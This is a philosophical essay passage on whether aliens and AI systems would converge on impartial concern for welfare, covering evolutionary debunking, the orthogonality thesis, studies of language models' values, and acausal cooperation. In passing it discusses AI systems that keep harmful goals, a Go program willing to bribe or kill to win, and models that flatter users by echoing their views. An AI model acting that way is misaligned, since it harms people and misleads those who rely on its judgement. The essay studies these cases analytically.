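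Street answers replies of this kind by arguing that grasping moral truths would take a specialised ability, which is no more likely to arise as an accidental by-product than the human eye is. If finding moral truths requires only general reasoning, however, as proving a theorem does, no such ability had to evolve. Crisp points out that the usefulness of arithmetic doesn't undermine our belief that 7 + 5 = 12. But an ancestor who miscounted the lions entering a cave could soon discover the mistake, while people who give a stranger's happiness too little weight have no comparable way to find out, so we have less evidence that our moral reasoning is reliable.

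Selective debunking may also spare more than de Lazari-Radek and Singer want. Crisp notes that selection should favour concern for oneself and one's relatives, rather than complete impartiality or complete selfishness. Pure egoism therefore seems to escape debunking as easily as benevolence does. Kahane adds that open egoists would have done badly in our ancestors' small, close-knit groups. If so, the argument casts doubt on favouring one's family but doesn't help us choose between caring about everyone and caring only about ourselves.

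Belief in universal benevolence might also be open to debunking. Cofnas (2020), in an Oxford doctoral thesis, offers a debunking explanation of how it could have arisen. Kahane also allows that such beliefs might have spread because they serve a useful social function. For example, a teacher who preaches concern for everyone may attract followers from many tribes, and the followers may prosper by cooperating. Such an explanation shows only what could have happened, but de Lazari-Radek and Singer's case depends partly on there being no plausible explanation of the belief that doesn't assume it is true.

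### Whether the badness of pain survives

Kahane's main objection is that the belief that pain is bad is even easier to debunk than favouritism, because animals that enjoyed being injured would have left few descendants. If an evolutionary origin discredits our preference for our own children, it should also discredit our belief that suffering is bad. We could then still be sure that everyone's good counts equally, but we would not know what that good consists of.

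De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that if every theory of well-being has this problem, none is worse off than the others. Kahane objects with an analogy to cult members who disagree about what makes their leader great. If they learn that they admire him only because someone brainwashed them, they should conclude that they have no reason to think him great, rather than go back to arguing about which of his qualities is best.

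Some theories of well-being might survive evolutionary debunking, because selection wouldn't have favoured them. Kahane's examples include ascetic contemplation of philosophical truths and celibate communion with God. A civilization that rejected every ethical belief evolution could explain might therefore promote these forms of well-being impartially without caring about agony.

Kahane argues that each way of rescuing the badness of pain also rescues favouritism:

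| Way to defend the belief that pain is bad | Matching defence of favouring one's own children |
|---|---|
| Careful reasoning supports it, whatever its origin | Many people say the same about favouring their children |
| We may rely on our deepest convictions when answering sceptics | For many people, this is one of their deepest convictions |
| Moral realism is false, so its evolutionary origin does no damage | The origin of favouritism then does no damage either |

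This leaves de Lazari-Radek and Singer with two options. They can keep realism and impartiality but give up the claim that pain is bad, or they can accept anti-realism and keep that claim but have no good argument for impartiality. Kahane suspects that even they would prefer the second. Neither option supports the hope that reasoning leads other civilizations to impartial welfarism, which requires both impartiality and the badness of suffering.

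Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, considers separately what follows if pain is bad and if it isn't. As Kahane explains the argument, if pain really is bad, evolution led us to a true belief about it, even though only injuries mattered for selection. If pain isn't bad, our belief is false, but it would be false whether or not Darwin was right. So evolution gives realists no new reason to worry. But other species could say the same about their own values. A philosopher from a hive species could reason that if workers' deaths really don't matter, evolution led her species to a true belief about them. She and we would both have a reason to feel reassured, but we would still disagree about whether those deaths matter.

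Bramble (2017), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments and Our Shared Hatred of Pain*, tries to break this symmetry by reversing the usual order of events. Kahane and Street assume that injuries hurt and that selection then favoured animals that hated the feeling. Bramble suggests that early animals already hated pain, perhaps because even a simple creature can tell that it is bad. Selection would then have favoured those that felt pain when injured, because they avoided injuries. If this happened on Earth, it could happen wherever animals feel pain, and every sentient species would start with at least one moral truth.

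Bramble admits a third possibility, that pain and the hatred of it evolved together as an efficient all-purpose warning. He finds this less plausible because any feeling could then have served as the warning, whereas pain seems to deserve our hatred. But the warning would be easier to ignore if our hatred of pain seemed undeserved, so selection might well make it seem deserved. Street also mentions patients who, after taking certain drugs, report that they still have the same sensation but no longer mind it. This suggests that the hatred is separate from the sensation.

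Street uses these cases to argue that the badness of pain depends on the creature's attitude toward it. If a patient came to enjoy the sensation of a broken leg, it would be odd to insist that the sensation itself still gave them a reason to stop it. If we reply that the sensation no longer counts as pain, because pain is by definition something the creature minds, then pain's badness still depends on the creature minding it.

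This conclusion still leaves some basis for convergence. If pain always involves an attitude against it, then all creatures that feel pain share at least some motive to end their own pain, even without an independent moral truth. Bramble's account gives them much the same starting point. But neither account gives an alien a reason to care about anyone else's pain, as Sidgwick's axiom was supposed to.

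### A hive whose workers don't count

Suppose a hive species has language, science and philosophers. Its members feel pain and pleasure, but a worker's death matters to them only as a loss of labour. A tunnel collapses on 100 old workers who are no longer useful. If nobody rescues them, each will suffer 2 units of pain and miss 10 units of future happiness. A rescue would use up food and cause 300 units of suffering in the rest of the colony.

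An impartial welfarist would send help, since the rescue prevents a loss of 1,200 units and causes a loss of 300. The hive would leave the workers to die even if it had learned to count their pain fully, because that pain comes to 200 units, less than the 300 lost through the rescue.

The case changes if the colony has room for only a fixed number of workers and would replace the dead with equally happy ones. On a view that adds up welfare, the replacements make up for the lost happiness, leaving only the 200 units of pain, so even a welfarist might let the workers die. A hive could therefore adopt impartial welfarism and still treat many deaths much as before. To see whether its values had changed, we would have to look at how it treats the deaths of workers who would not be replaced.

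Suppose the hive's philosophers spend 100,000 years reflecting on unreplaced deaths. On Street's view, they would start from the belief that a worker's life matters only because it helps the colony. If asked why the queen's death is a tragedy and a worker's isn't, they would answer that the queen lays eggs. That answer fits everything else they value, so reflection would give them no reason to change. They might become much better at protecting useful workers and still abandon the old ones.

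De Lazari-Radek and Singer would expect the philosophers to notice eventually that a worker's happiness is good for her just as the queen's is good for the queen, and that laying eggs doesn't make the queen's happiness count for more. If reason can establish universal benevolence, at least some of these philosophers should accept it, as they would a surprising theorem. Their acceptance would justify Sidgwick's confidence in the superior bee.

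The philosophers might also learn about evolution and try selective debunking themselves. They should then distrust their devotion to the colony, because selection explains it. Selection doesn't explain why a rare worker thinks her own happiness matters most, since it worked against such workers. The method that led de Lazari-Radek and Singer to reject selfishness could therefore make selfishness look more credible to the hive. Universal benevolence might survive as well, since selection wouldn't favour equal concern for rival colonies, but the hive would need another argument to choose between it and selfishness. Two species can follow the same method correctly and distrust different values because they evolved differently.

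We could learn a good deal from observing such a species. Suppose, for illustration, that the hive has a 50% chance of coming to value its workers for their own sake if the realist account is true, and a 5% chance if Street's account is true. If the hive did so without outside influence, the odds in favour of the realist account would rise tenfold. If it didn't, they would fall only by about half (0.50/0.95), because the hive might need more time.

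### An ideally coherent Caligula

Street's later paper *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* discusses an even more extreme mind, an ideally coherent version of Caligula, the Roman emperor notorious for cruelty. This imaginary Caligula wants only to make others suffer as much as possible, knows all the relevant facts and reasons without error. Street accepts that he makes no mistake by being cruel.

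Most realists would say that he has a strong reason to stop and fails to see it. But they can agree with Street that making his values more consistent wouldn't change him, because his values are already consistent. To change, he would have to recognise a truth that doesn't follow from his own values, and then care about it. Anyone who expects all intelligent beings to become kinder just by resolving their inner conflicts has to explain how a mind without such conflicts would become kinder.

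The Caligula example shows that a mind could want only others' suffering, but not that such minds are common. Evolution produces mixtures of urges, and a species with only that desire would neglect its young and die out. Most evolved minds probably have conflicting urges that reflection could resolve, though possibly in favour of cruelty.

Another of Street's examples, which comes from Parfit, shows how a conflict can give someone a reason to change. A man cares about his pain on every day except future Tuesdays, so he will happily schedule an agonising operation for next Tuesday to avoid mild pain on Monday. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post replying to Street, describes what happens if his preferences change at midnight. On Tuesday he bitterly regrets the operation, so his earlier and later selves are in effect in conflict. Unlike Caligula, he can object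 to his own values without appealing to an independent moral truth.

Whether the hive could change in this way depends on how its workers experience death. If they feel no more distress at dying than a skin cell does, no worker objects to the hive's values, and the hive is in the same position as Caligula. If a trapped worker desperately wants to live, she has a complaint that the others could recognise from their own narrow escapes. Selection would probably leave workers with some fear of death, since a colony loses labour whenever a worker dies needlessly. The hive's philosophers could appeal to that fear, but the other workers would still have to care that the trapped worker was afraid.

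## Whether greater intelligence brings better goals, and what AI systems show

The last claim in the realist argument for convergence is that discovering moral truth changes what a civilization does. Otherwise, the discovery can't make the civilization kinder. The hive's philosophers could prove that a worker's suffering matters as much as the queen's and still leave the old workers under the rubble. Whether the proof would change what they do depends on how moral beliefs are connected to motives, and on whether minds tend to get better goals as they become more intelligent. AI systems are an obvious place to look for evidence because only they and humans can discuss ethics, although they learned most of what they know about ethics from us.

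### Knowing what is right and doing it

If internalists are right that moral judgements always motivate, a hive philosopher who became convinced that workers matter would feel some pull to start digging. Externalists think she could hold that belief without feeling any pull.

Soares doesn't believe in objective values, and argues that they would make no difference to us even if they existed. If explorers found a pile of sand that happened to spell out values in Morse code, they wouldn't adopt those values just because they had read them. An internalist could answer that reading the values is different from judging them correct, and that anyone who judged them correct would already have some motive to act on them. But then an alien could learn everything about the sand, or about human ethics, without judging those values correct.

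In Forethought's essay on convergence, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that moral truth might not change people's behaviour, whether or not moral beliefs motivate them. If moral beliefs do motivate people, those who suspect that acting on the truth would mean giving up a lot may prefer not to learn it, just as some people avoid lectures about giving to charity. If they don't, people may agree that they should give and still keep their money.

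Avoiding a moral truth is harder for a civilization than for one person. Among billions of philosophers over a million years, some will accept a sound argument even when they dislike its conclusion, and others will hear about it. But the people it convinces may have no power over what everyone else does.

People can want to do good without wanting to do whatever turns out to be best. A woman might work to help the poor because she thinks it is the best thing to do, but carry on even if she learned that something else was better. Only someone who wants to do whatever is best would reliably change course after a moral discovery, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think few people are like this. For example, someone buying a birthday present for their partner may suspect that, after countless years of reflection, they would see no reason to favour their partner over a stranger, but they will probably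 still buy the present.

Even a weak motive to help others might lead a very rich civilization to give away most of its resources. Suppose each extra unit of resources a civilization spends on itself benefits it less than the last, but it values every unit it spends on others equally. Let spending *s* units on itself be worth 1,000 × ln(*s*), and each unit spent on others be worth 1. An extra unit for itself is then worth about 1,000/*s*, so it should spend 1,000 units on itself and the rest on others. With 1,000 units it would give nothing away, but with a million it would give away 99.9%.

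MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that great wealth shifts spending towards the desires that are hardest to satisfy, but point out that these desires need not be altruistic. Someone might always want another galaxy for their collection, or another shrine to themselves. Present-day billionaires also give away only a small share of what their wealth could earn. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that their combined wealth of about $16 trillion could earn $800 billion a year, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of those potential earnings.

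### What the orthogonality thesis claims

A mind might also ignore moral truth because it already wants something else and is very good at getting it. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argued that greater intelligence would not prevent this. According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, intelligence of almost any level "could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal". By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and by a final goal he means a terminal value. An extremely intelligent machine could therefore want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

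The orthogonality thesis has exceptions. A very simple mind may be unable to hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long. Armstrong (2013), in *General Purpose Intelligence*, calls the thesis false if taken literally. He defends a restricted version, that highly intelligent agents can exist with nearly any final goal, provided the goal isn't too complicated to use and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence.

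The thesis fits David Hume's view that beliefs alone never motivate anyone, but it doesn't depend on it. Bostrom points out that an agent might have other desires strong enough to outweigh any moral belief. It might also plan very well but lack whatever ability people use to grasp moral truths. Parfit's imagined man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays may be irrational, but he could still be very good at getting what he wants.

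One of Armstrong's arguments shows how someone could assemble an intelligent agent with an arbitrary goal:

1. Suppose that people can build a superintelligent system that only answers questions about the world, including what would happen if someone took a certain action.
2. They connect it to a less intelligent agent that wants, for example, to cover a planet with shrines.
3. The agent asks what each of its options would lead to, and picks the one that produces the most shrines.
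4. Together, the two form a superintelligent agent that wants shrines.

Anyone who thinks high intelligence guarantees good goals must deny that people could build the question-answering system. They could say that any system able to answer such questions would also understand ethics and refuse to help. But every planner has to predict the results of its actions, and Armstrong finds it hard to believe that only agents with certain goals could have this general skill.

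### Possible minds and likely minds

The orthogonality thesis is about which minds could exist, and it implies little about how common they are. If you toss a coin 1,000 times, any sequence of heads and tails is possible, but more than 99% of sequences contain between 450 and 550 heads. Similarly, a species that wants only shrines could be possible even if evolution almost always produced animals that care about their young.

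Bostrom notes that a combination of intelligence and goals may be possible without being easy to build. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people often defend a claim about what is possible, then rely on a stronger claim about what is likely, and so exaggerate the chance of hostile AI. The same mistake could make us too pessimistic about aliens. If the orthogonality thesis is true, intelligence alone won't make a mind kind, but most civilizations could still become kind because of how their minds usually develop.

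Human examples don't suggest a strong link between intelligence and kindness. Armstrong lists brilliant scientists who were humanitarian, such as Darwin, and others who did terrible things, such as Shirō Ishii, who led Japan's biological warfare research in the Second World War. This evidence is anecdotal, and the difference in intelligence between any two humans may be tiny compared with the difference between us and a civilization a million years older.

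### Whether an intelligent mind would reconsider its goals

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving given goals. But they think a general intelligence could also ask whether its goals are worth having. They compare a foot soldier, who works out how to carry out an order, with a general, who must keep asking what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

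They also imagine a Go program capable enough to realise that it could win by bribing its opponent or killing all humans. They ask why a program that can think that far beyond the board would never realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. Humans sometimes reconsider their goals and act on their conclusions, so it would be strange if a far more intelligent mind could not.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that such a mind could reconsider its goals but doubts that it would change them. It would have to judge any new goal by its current one, because it has no other standard. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips would switch to protecting ecosystems only if that led to more paperclips, which it would rarely do. Müller and Cannon's example of a general gives little support for a change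 of final goals, because she still wants to win the war when she gives up the battle.

Häggström describes one case in which a paperclip maximizer would change its goal. A more powerful machine threatens to destroy the maximizer and any paperclips it finds, but offers to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if the maximizer adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems. The maximizer accepts because this yields the most paperclips, so the change has nothing to do with moral insight.

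Häggström admits that this reply is partly circular, because it assumes that an intelligent mind can have a stable goal of this kind. The assumption would be false if moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent mind can learn them, and learning them compels it to act on them. This last condition is stronger than ordinary internalism, which holds that a moral belief gives some motive to act, but not necessarily the strongest one. Häggström doubts that all three conditions hold but doesn't rule it out.

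Following a suggestion by Armstrong, Häggström pictures a mind's goals moving through a space of possible goals as the mind reflects. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the goals could settle almost anywhere. If all three conditions hold, they end at the moral truth wherever they start. There could also be a moderate number of attractors, each reached from a different set of starting goals, and impartial welfarism might be one of them.

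Häggström's reply works better for a machine with one clear goal than for an evolved species. He thinks humans are so willing to change their goals partly because we don't know exactly what our final goals are. Evolved aliens would probably also have many conflicting urges, so they might not be able to tell from their existing goals whether to accept a new one. Bostrom also mentions an agent that wants to become motivated by compassion. Some humans have this wish, so they already accept a reason to become kinder. A species without this wish could be just as intelligent and have no reason to change.

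Philosophical arguments could also make a mind less kind. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, point out that evolutionary debunking arguments imply that human values should change drastically, so they could change the values of an AI that accepted them. For example, an AI that began with human values might conclude that the evolutionary origin of our belief that pain is bad discredits that belief, and stop trying to prevent pain. They think an AI whose values worsened in this way would probably be vulnerable to other failures too.

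### Comparing aliens with machines

Bostrom thinks an AI could be much less like us than an alien would be. He wouldn't be surprised if an intelligent alien cared about food, injury, disease and its offspring, and if a social alien also resented cheats and cared about its reputation. An AI need not care about any of these things for their own sake.

Soares also expects AI systems built by current methods to share less with us than aliens do, partly because developers train them to do well at tasks that seem to require intelligence rather than to survive and reproduce. He finds it plausible that aliens share many of our values, but implausible that an AI would if its developers failed to give it the goals they intended.

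Aliens who share more of our values could also be more dangerous. A species that understands and cares about suffering might come to enjoy causing it, whereas a paperclip-maximizing machine would be indifferent to it. Soares therefore expects both the best and the worst non-human civilizations to be conscious aliens rather than machines, though he guesses that shared values do more good than harm on average.

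Barnett (2024), in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, is more optimistic about machines that don't share human preferences. Barnett doesn't think their civilization would clearly be worse than ours by the standards of a total utilitarian, who wants as much welfare as possible. AI systems that learn mostly from human writing would probably absorb human ideas about what is valuable, so their goals would not be random. Even a machine with an odd goal might enjoy achieving it, as a person enjoys buying a luxury watch.

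Barnett also points out that humans set a low standard. Few people want to create happy lives for their own sake, apart from having children, and people breed enormous numbers of animals for food. Most people would rather leave wild habitats alone than intervene to help the animals in them. An AI civilization might have fewer such attitudes, so Barnett thinks it could be better or worse than a human one.

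This comparison is about how much welfare would exist, not how many minds would care about it. Happy paperclip makers would add to the universe's happiness without being impartial welfarists, because they would value only paperclips. A small number of sincere welfarists might also produce more welfare than everyone else combined. If they controlled 1% of a civilization's resources, and each unit they used created 1,000 times as much welfare as a unit of ordinary economic activity creates by accident, they would produce about ten times as much welfare as the other 99% (1,000 against 99).

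Christiano takes a position between these two in a 2018 essay, *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* The essay distinguishes whether an AI deserves moral concern from whether we should be glad to let it inherit the universe. People who would be glad tend to compare AI systems to children, who may have strange tastes but will make something worthwhile of their lives. Christiano thinks comparing AI systems to corporations is just as accurate, and imagines an automated PepsiCo spreading through space and maximising its own equivalent of profit. One reader, discussing a later essay about Christiano's, *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI*, wonders whether even concern for all sentient beings is too human a value to expect of other minds.

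### What language models choose

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave language models many pairs of outcomes, asked which they preferred, and checked whether a single scale of value could explain the answers. Such a scale fitted the answers of larger and more capable models better, and these models' preferences were also more alike. But the preferences were not impartial. GPT-4o, for example, implicitly valued lives in Pakistan above lives in the United States. The growing similarity looks like convergence, but it could also arise because larger models are trained on more of the same text.

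AI models' answers about animals resemble the attitudes of many humans. In *Speciesism in AI* (2025), Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues tested models on 1,003 items about the treatment of animals. The models usually recognised when a statement discriminated against animals but rarely condemned it. In other tests, they often wrote justifications for harming farmed animals but refused to do so for other animals. But when a question described a human and an animal as having equal mental capacities, they did not favour the human. This suggests that their answers depend on mental capacity rather than on species itself. Giving weight to mental capacity is still different from counting equal suffering equally.

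A 2026 project called *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament* tested whether written instructions, called constitutions, could change models' moral choices. The constitutions were based partly on ECL, the proposal to benefit distant agents who reason as we do. The project wrote them by having language models play six delegates with different ethical outlooks, who proposed changes to 37 principles. One delegate represented the "cosmic host", Bostrom's term for powerful civilizations or other beings whose preferences might set norms for everyone. The project varied this delegate's weight from 0% to 90%.

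Other models then read a constitution and responded to 30 scenarios resembling science fiction or myth. In each, they could put human welfare first, reduce suffering or follow cosmic norms. Without a constitution, Anthropic's Claude models most often put human welfare first, while OpenAI's models most often chose to reduce suffering. The constitution that gave the cosmic host the most weight had very different effects even on models from the same company:

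| Model | Human welfare | Reducing suffering | Cosmic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −18 points | +15 points | +4 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −14 points | +5 points | +10 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −3 points | no change | +3 points |

The figures are changes in the percentage of scenarios in which each model made that choice. They don't all sum to zero because of rounding. Google's Gemini 3 Pro moved further towards cosmic norms, from 18% of scenarios to 35%. The shift was larger, at 25 points, when the constitution left out aliens and human welfare and kept only abstract advice about choosing policies that similar agents could share.

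In one scenario, a machine called the Empathy Engine served cosmic cooperation but made trillions of simulated beings suffer. Several models chose to keep it running, but after reading the constitution they chose to prevent the suffering. The constitution encouraged them to respect cosmic norms, but it also gave priority to preventing severe suffering.

If intelligence by itself led to one set of values, we would expect these models to agree more and a few pages of instructions to matter less. But the evidence is limited. Most of the tests used only three runs per scenario, language models wrote both the scenarios and the constitutions, and developers have since released much more capable models. A model may also choose differently in a story than it would with real power.

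Ethical training sometimes affects behaviour well beyond the cases it covers. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour then fell to about zero in a test that put them in fictional dilemmas. Training models instead on cases like those in the test improved their scores on that test but not in separate audits. This suggests that learning to explain what is right can carry over better than practising the right answers.

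Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A machine civilization might therefore defend impartial principles when discussing ethics but ignore them when running its factories, much as many humans condemn cruelty but buy factory-farmed chicken.

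### Whether "good" is a natural category

Some categories are so useful for making sense of the world that very different learners will probably find them. AI researchers call these natural abstractions, and "tree" is a plausible example. If "good" is one too, aliens and machines might discover it.

In a 2026 dialogue with tutor vals, the researcher davidad, who directs an AI safety programme at the British research agency ARIA, discusses how his views on whether intelligence brings good values have changed. In 2012 he expected advanced minds to be drawn towards good values. Then the Go program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players, and he realised that a system could become a superb strategist without acquiring any wisdom. He now thinks that language models do acquire some wisdom, because the easiest way for them to become capable is to learn nearly all human concepts, including goodness,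 and make them more coherent.

He expects independent minds to agree on the value of consciousness, compassion and the relief of suffering, but not on details such as the cosmic importance of offering incense. This is close to predicting that they will converge on impartial welfarism, although compassion for everyone need not mean counting everyone equally. He expects this agreement to extend beyond Earth less because of language models than because of a theory that minds across many universes form coalitions and favour others like themselves.

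According to davidad, specifying a starting point from which a mind will develop good values takes perhaps billions of bits of information. An AI that learned only from rewards would almost never find such a starting point, but human literature contains enough information to provide one. If so, the success of language models depends on what humans have already written. An alien civilization would need similar information from its own evolution and culture, and we don't know how often that happens.

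In another 2026 exchange, *Dialogue*, Gabriel Alfour argues that neither humans nor language models have discovered a natural category of goodness. Alfour thinks people's moral judgement is fairly good in familiar situations but fails badly elsewhere, and that models give contradictory answers when a question is reworded. If davidad had found the category, Alfour would expect it to help with hard questions such as abortion and choosing embryos for their genes. davidad answered some of these questions, but the two still disagreed. davidad gives abortion in the first few weeks of pregnancy almost no moral weight, for instance, while Alfour objects that it has real weight for many people.

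One disagreement about abortion doesn't show that there is no such category, since people can share a concept and still apply it differently. As davidad says, a student who understands calculus can still make mistakes in an exam. But then it is hard to say what would count as evidence against his view. He doesn't think question-and-answer tests can measure whether a model understands goodness, and relies instead on the judgement of people who have spent more than a thousand hours talking to models.

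His own confidence returned largely through such conversations. Alfour had expected this, because models tend to give people answers that suit their way of thinking. A model that restated each user's views more eloquently could seem wise to people who completely disagree with each other, so a user's sense that a model understands goodness is weak evidence that it does.

### Why many models are not many samples

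Even if every language model cared about all sentient beings, we would learn little about aliens. The models learned from human writing, including the works of Bentham and Śāntideva, and human developers then trained them to behave in ways that people approve of. Because the models share these human influences, their agreement would not show that each had come to care about all sentient beings independently.

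If the answers of *n* models all have a correlation of *ρ* with each other, they give as much information about the average as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent models would. For 20 models with a correlation of 0.9, figures chosen for illustration, that is about 1.1. Even this number overstates the evidence about other civilizations, because what the models share comes largely from humanity, which we had already counted.

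Systems that learn without human writing would be better evidence. AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, and became extremely good at all three without developing any moral outlook. But board games involve nobody who could be hurt, so AlphaZero had no opportunity to learn about others' welfare. Its example therefore doesn't show that a more general mind would also lack concern for others.

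Researchers could in principle train general agents from scratch in many simulated worlds, some where the agents have to raise young and trade favours and others where they live alone. The agents would never read human writing or be rewarded for helping those who could not help them in return. If agents from nearly all these worlds came to protect the weak even when this left them worse off, that would be much stronger evidence of convergence than any survey of language models. If only agents from the cooperative worlds did so, that would suggest that concern for others depends more on a mind's history than on its intelligence.

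## Norms that civilizations could agree on without sharing values

Civilizations with very different values could still follow many of the same rules. Suppose two neighbouring civilizations sign a treaty against torturing prisoners. One thinks agony is terrible for anyone who feels it. The other signs only because it wants to trade with its neighbour, and would go back to torture if the trade stopped being profitable. This second civilization follows a norm, a rule that members of a group expect each other to follow, but it doesn't value the prisoners' welfare for its own sake.

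A visitor who saw only the treaty could easily overestimate how much the two civilizations have in common. Suppose that 20% of civilizations care about prisoners for their own sake, and that all of these sign such treaties. If 90% of the others also sign out of self-interest, a signatory has only a 22% chance of caring. If only 10% of the others sign, the chance is 71%. So the more useful a norm is to everyone, the less we can infer about values from its popularity. We would learn more from how a civilization treats prisoners that nobody else knows about.

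Norms can also turn into values. In *acausal normalcy*, an essay on norms between civilizations that never meet, Critch (2023) points out that some beings probably follow a popular norm as a means and others for its own sake. Critch adds that evolution and debate can turn either attitude into the other. A society that banned cruelty to please its trading partners might, after a thousand years, teach its children that cruelty is wrong in itself.

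### Cooperating with someone who thinks as you do

Oesterheld argues that civilizations could act as if they had an agreement without ever communicating. The argument for this proposal, called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), starts from a game devised by the writer Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter, cannot talk to each other, and each care only about their own money. Anyone who replies "C", for cooperate, gives $2 to each of the other 19. Anyone who replies "D", for defect, gets $5. Whatever the others do, a player makes $5 more by defecting. But each player gets $38 if everyone cooperates and only $5 if everyone defects.

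Now suppose the other 19 players are exact copies of you in identical rooms. Your choice doesn't cause theirs, but they will choose whatever you choose, so you will get either $38 or $5. Oesterheld thinks you should cooperate.

If the other players merely think in similar ways, your choice is weaker evidence of theirs. Suppose each of them is *d* more likely to cooperate if you cooperate than if you defect. Cooperating then raises your expected gain from them by 38 × *d* dollars and costs you $5, so it is worthwhile if *d* is more than 5/38, or about 13 percentage points. With 1,001 players, *d* would only need to exceed a quarter of a percentage point, because so many others could benefit you.

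ECL applies this reasoning to the universe:

1. The universe is so large that it contains many agents who reason about such problems as we do.
2. Some of them have different values from ours and care about what happens in our region.
3. We can sometimes do a lot for their values at little cost to our own.
4. If we decide to do this, that is evidence that similar agents elsewhere are helping values like ours.
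5. So we should expect our own values to gain if we help theirs.

In one of Oesterheld's examples, an agent who cares only about reducing suffering lives where hardly any is left. This agent can either reduce suffering by one more unit or provide 100 units of benefit to distant agents who also value art, science and happy lives. Elsewhere, an art lover lives among many interesting things and many miserable creatures, whom she could easily help. If the two reason alike, each has reason to expect that when one helps the other's values, the other does the same. Both then do better by their own standards, and the art lover relieves a great deal of suffering even though she doesn't care about it.

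This reason to cooperate holds only while the agents know little about each other. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker who reliably predicts the players' replies and tells one player that 18 of the other 19 will defect. Her own choice then gives her almost no further evidence about theirs, so she has no reason to cooperate. People on Earth often have good evidence about what others will do, but we know nothing about any particular distant civilization.

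Many philosophers would reject the final step. Causal decision theorists think a choice should depend only on what it causes, and our kindness causes nothing in a galaxy we can never reach. Newcomb's problem is the standard test case for this dispute. In a survey Oesterheld cites, about 30% of professional philosophers favoured the causal answer and about 20% the alternative, and specialists in decision theory were especially likely to favour the causal one. Even people who accept the reasoning might doubt that it extends to aliens. If an alien's mind handles such problems in an entirely different way, our choice is no evidence about what it will do.

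### How much weight welfare would get

Oesterheld argues that all the cooperators should pursue the same compromise, which is a weighted sum of their values:

*U* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + …

Each *u* scores outcomes by one agent's values, and each *w* is the weight given to those values. A theorem that goes back to the economist John Harsanyi shows, roughly, that a compromise must be a weighted sum of this form if it ranks outcomes consistently and never goes against a preference that everyone shares.

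The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Equal weights would give a millionaire little reason to join a compromise with a beggar, since she would spend half her fortune on the beggar's wishes and get little in return. Oesterheld therefore suggests that the gains from the compromise should probably be proportional to the resources that the holders of each value contribute. A value gets more weight if more cooperators hold it or if they contribute more resources. How strongly they feel is harder to account for, because there is no natural unit for comparing different agents' scores. Multiplying all of one agent's scores by 100 wouldn't change any choice that agent makes alone, but it would make that agent's values dominate the sum.

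Suppose the cooperators hold three values (welfare, knowledge and monuments), scores on these values are comparable, and all cooperators contribute equal resources. Each value's weight is then the share of cooperators who hold it. One cooperator has a spare star and four ways to use it. The last three columns show the weighted totals if welfarists are 0%, 5% or 50% of the cooperators and the rest are split 3:2 between knowledge and monuments.

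| Use of the star | Welfare score | Knowledge score | Monument score | Total at 0% | Total at 5% | Total at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colony of happy beings | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.1 | **5.3** |
| Research station with contented workers | 1 | 9.5 | 0 | 5.7 | **5.5** | 3.4 |
| Research station with suffering workers | −10 | 10 | 0 | **6.0** | 5.2 | −2.0 |
| Giant monument | 0 | 0 | 10 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 2.0 |

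The compromise favours the research station with suffering workers, which produces slightly more knowledge, until welfarists have about 2.7% of the weight. It then favours the station with contented workers until welfarists have about 36%, and the happy colony above that. A small share of welfarists could therefore prevent cruelty that adds little knowledge, but filling space with happy beings would take a much larger share. A small share could not prevent cruelty that adds a lot of knowledge. If the contented workers produced only half as much knowledge as the suffering ones, a 5% share for welfarists would not be enough to prevent the suffering.

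Welfarists could be more common among cooperators than among civilizations in general. An agent can gain from ECL only if it cares about distant places, which welfarists do by definition. A civilization that only wants monuments on its own planet would gain nothing. Suppose 300 of 1,000 civilizations are welfarist, and half of these cooperate, but only a tenth of the other 700 do. Welfarists would then be 150 of the 220 cooperators, or 68%, compared with 30% of all civilizations.

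Agents with terrible values can still follow ECL. Oesterheld imagines Hofstadter's game played by 20 sadists, with hours to torture a slave as the prize instead of dollars. With the same numbers, cooperation gives each sadist 38 hours instead of 5. Similarly, a civilization that treats its research workers well for the sake of distant welfarists may not care about the workers themselves. If it became convinced that no welfarists existed, it would switch to the cruel station.

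ECL also gives weight to beings that reason, whether or not they feel. Another of Oesterheld's characters, Luca, cares mainly about conscious experience and believes that ordinary computation cannot produce it. He thinks some universes are computations whose inhabitants reason as people do but feel nothing. Oesterheld argues that Luca still has reason to help these inhabitants get what they want, because helping them is evidence that other agents will help him. Chickens can suffer but can't follow this reasoning, and Oesterheld concludes that cooperators lose nothing by leaving out agents who don't cooperate in this way. ECL therefore protects chickens only if enough cooperators already care about them.

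### Norms that are easy to guess

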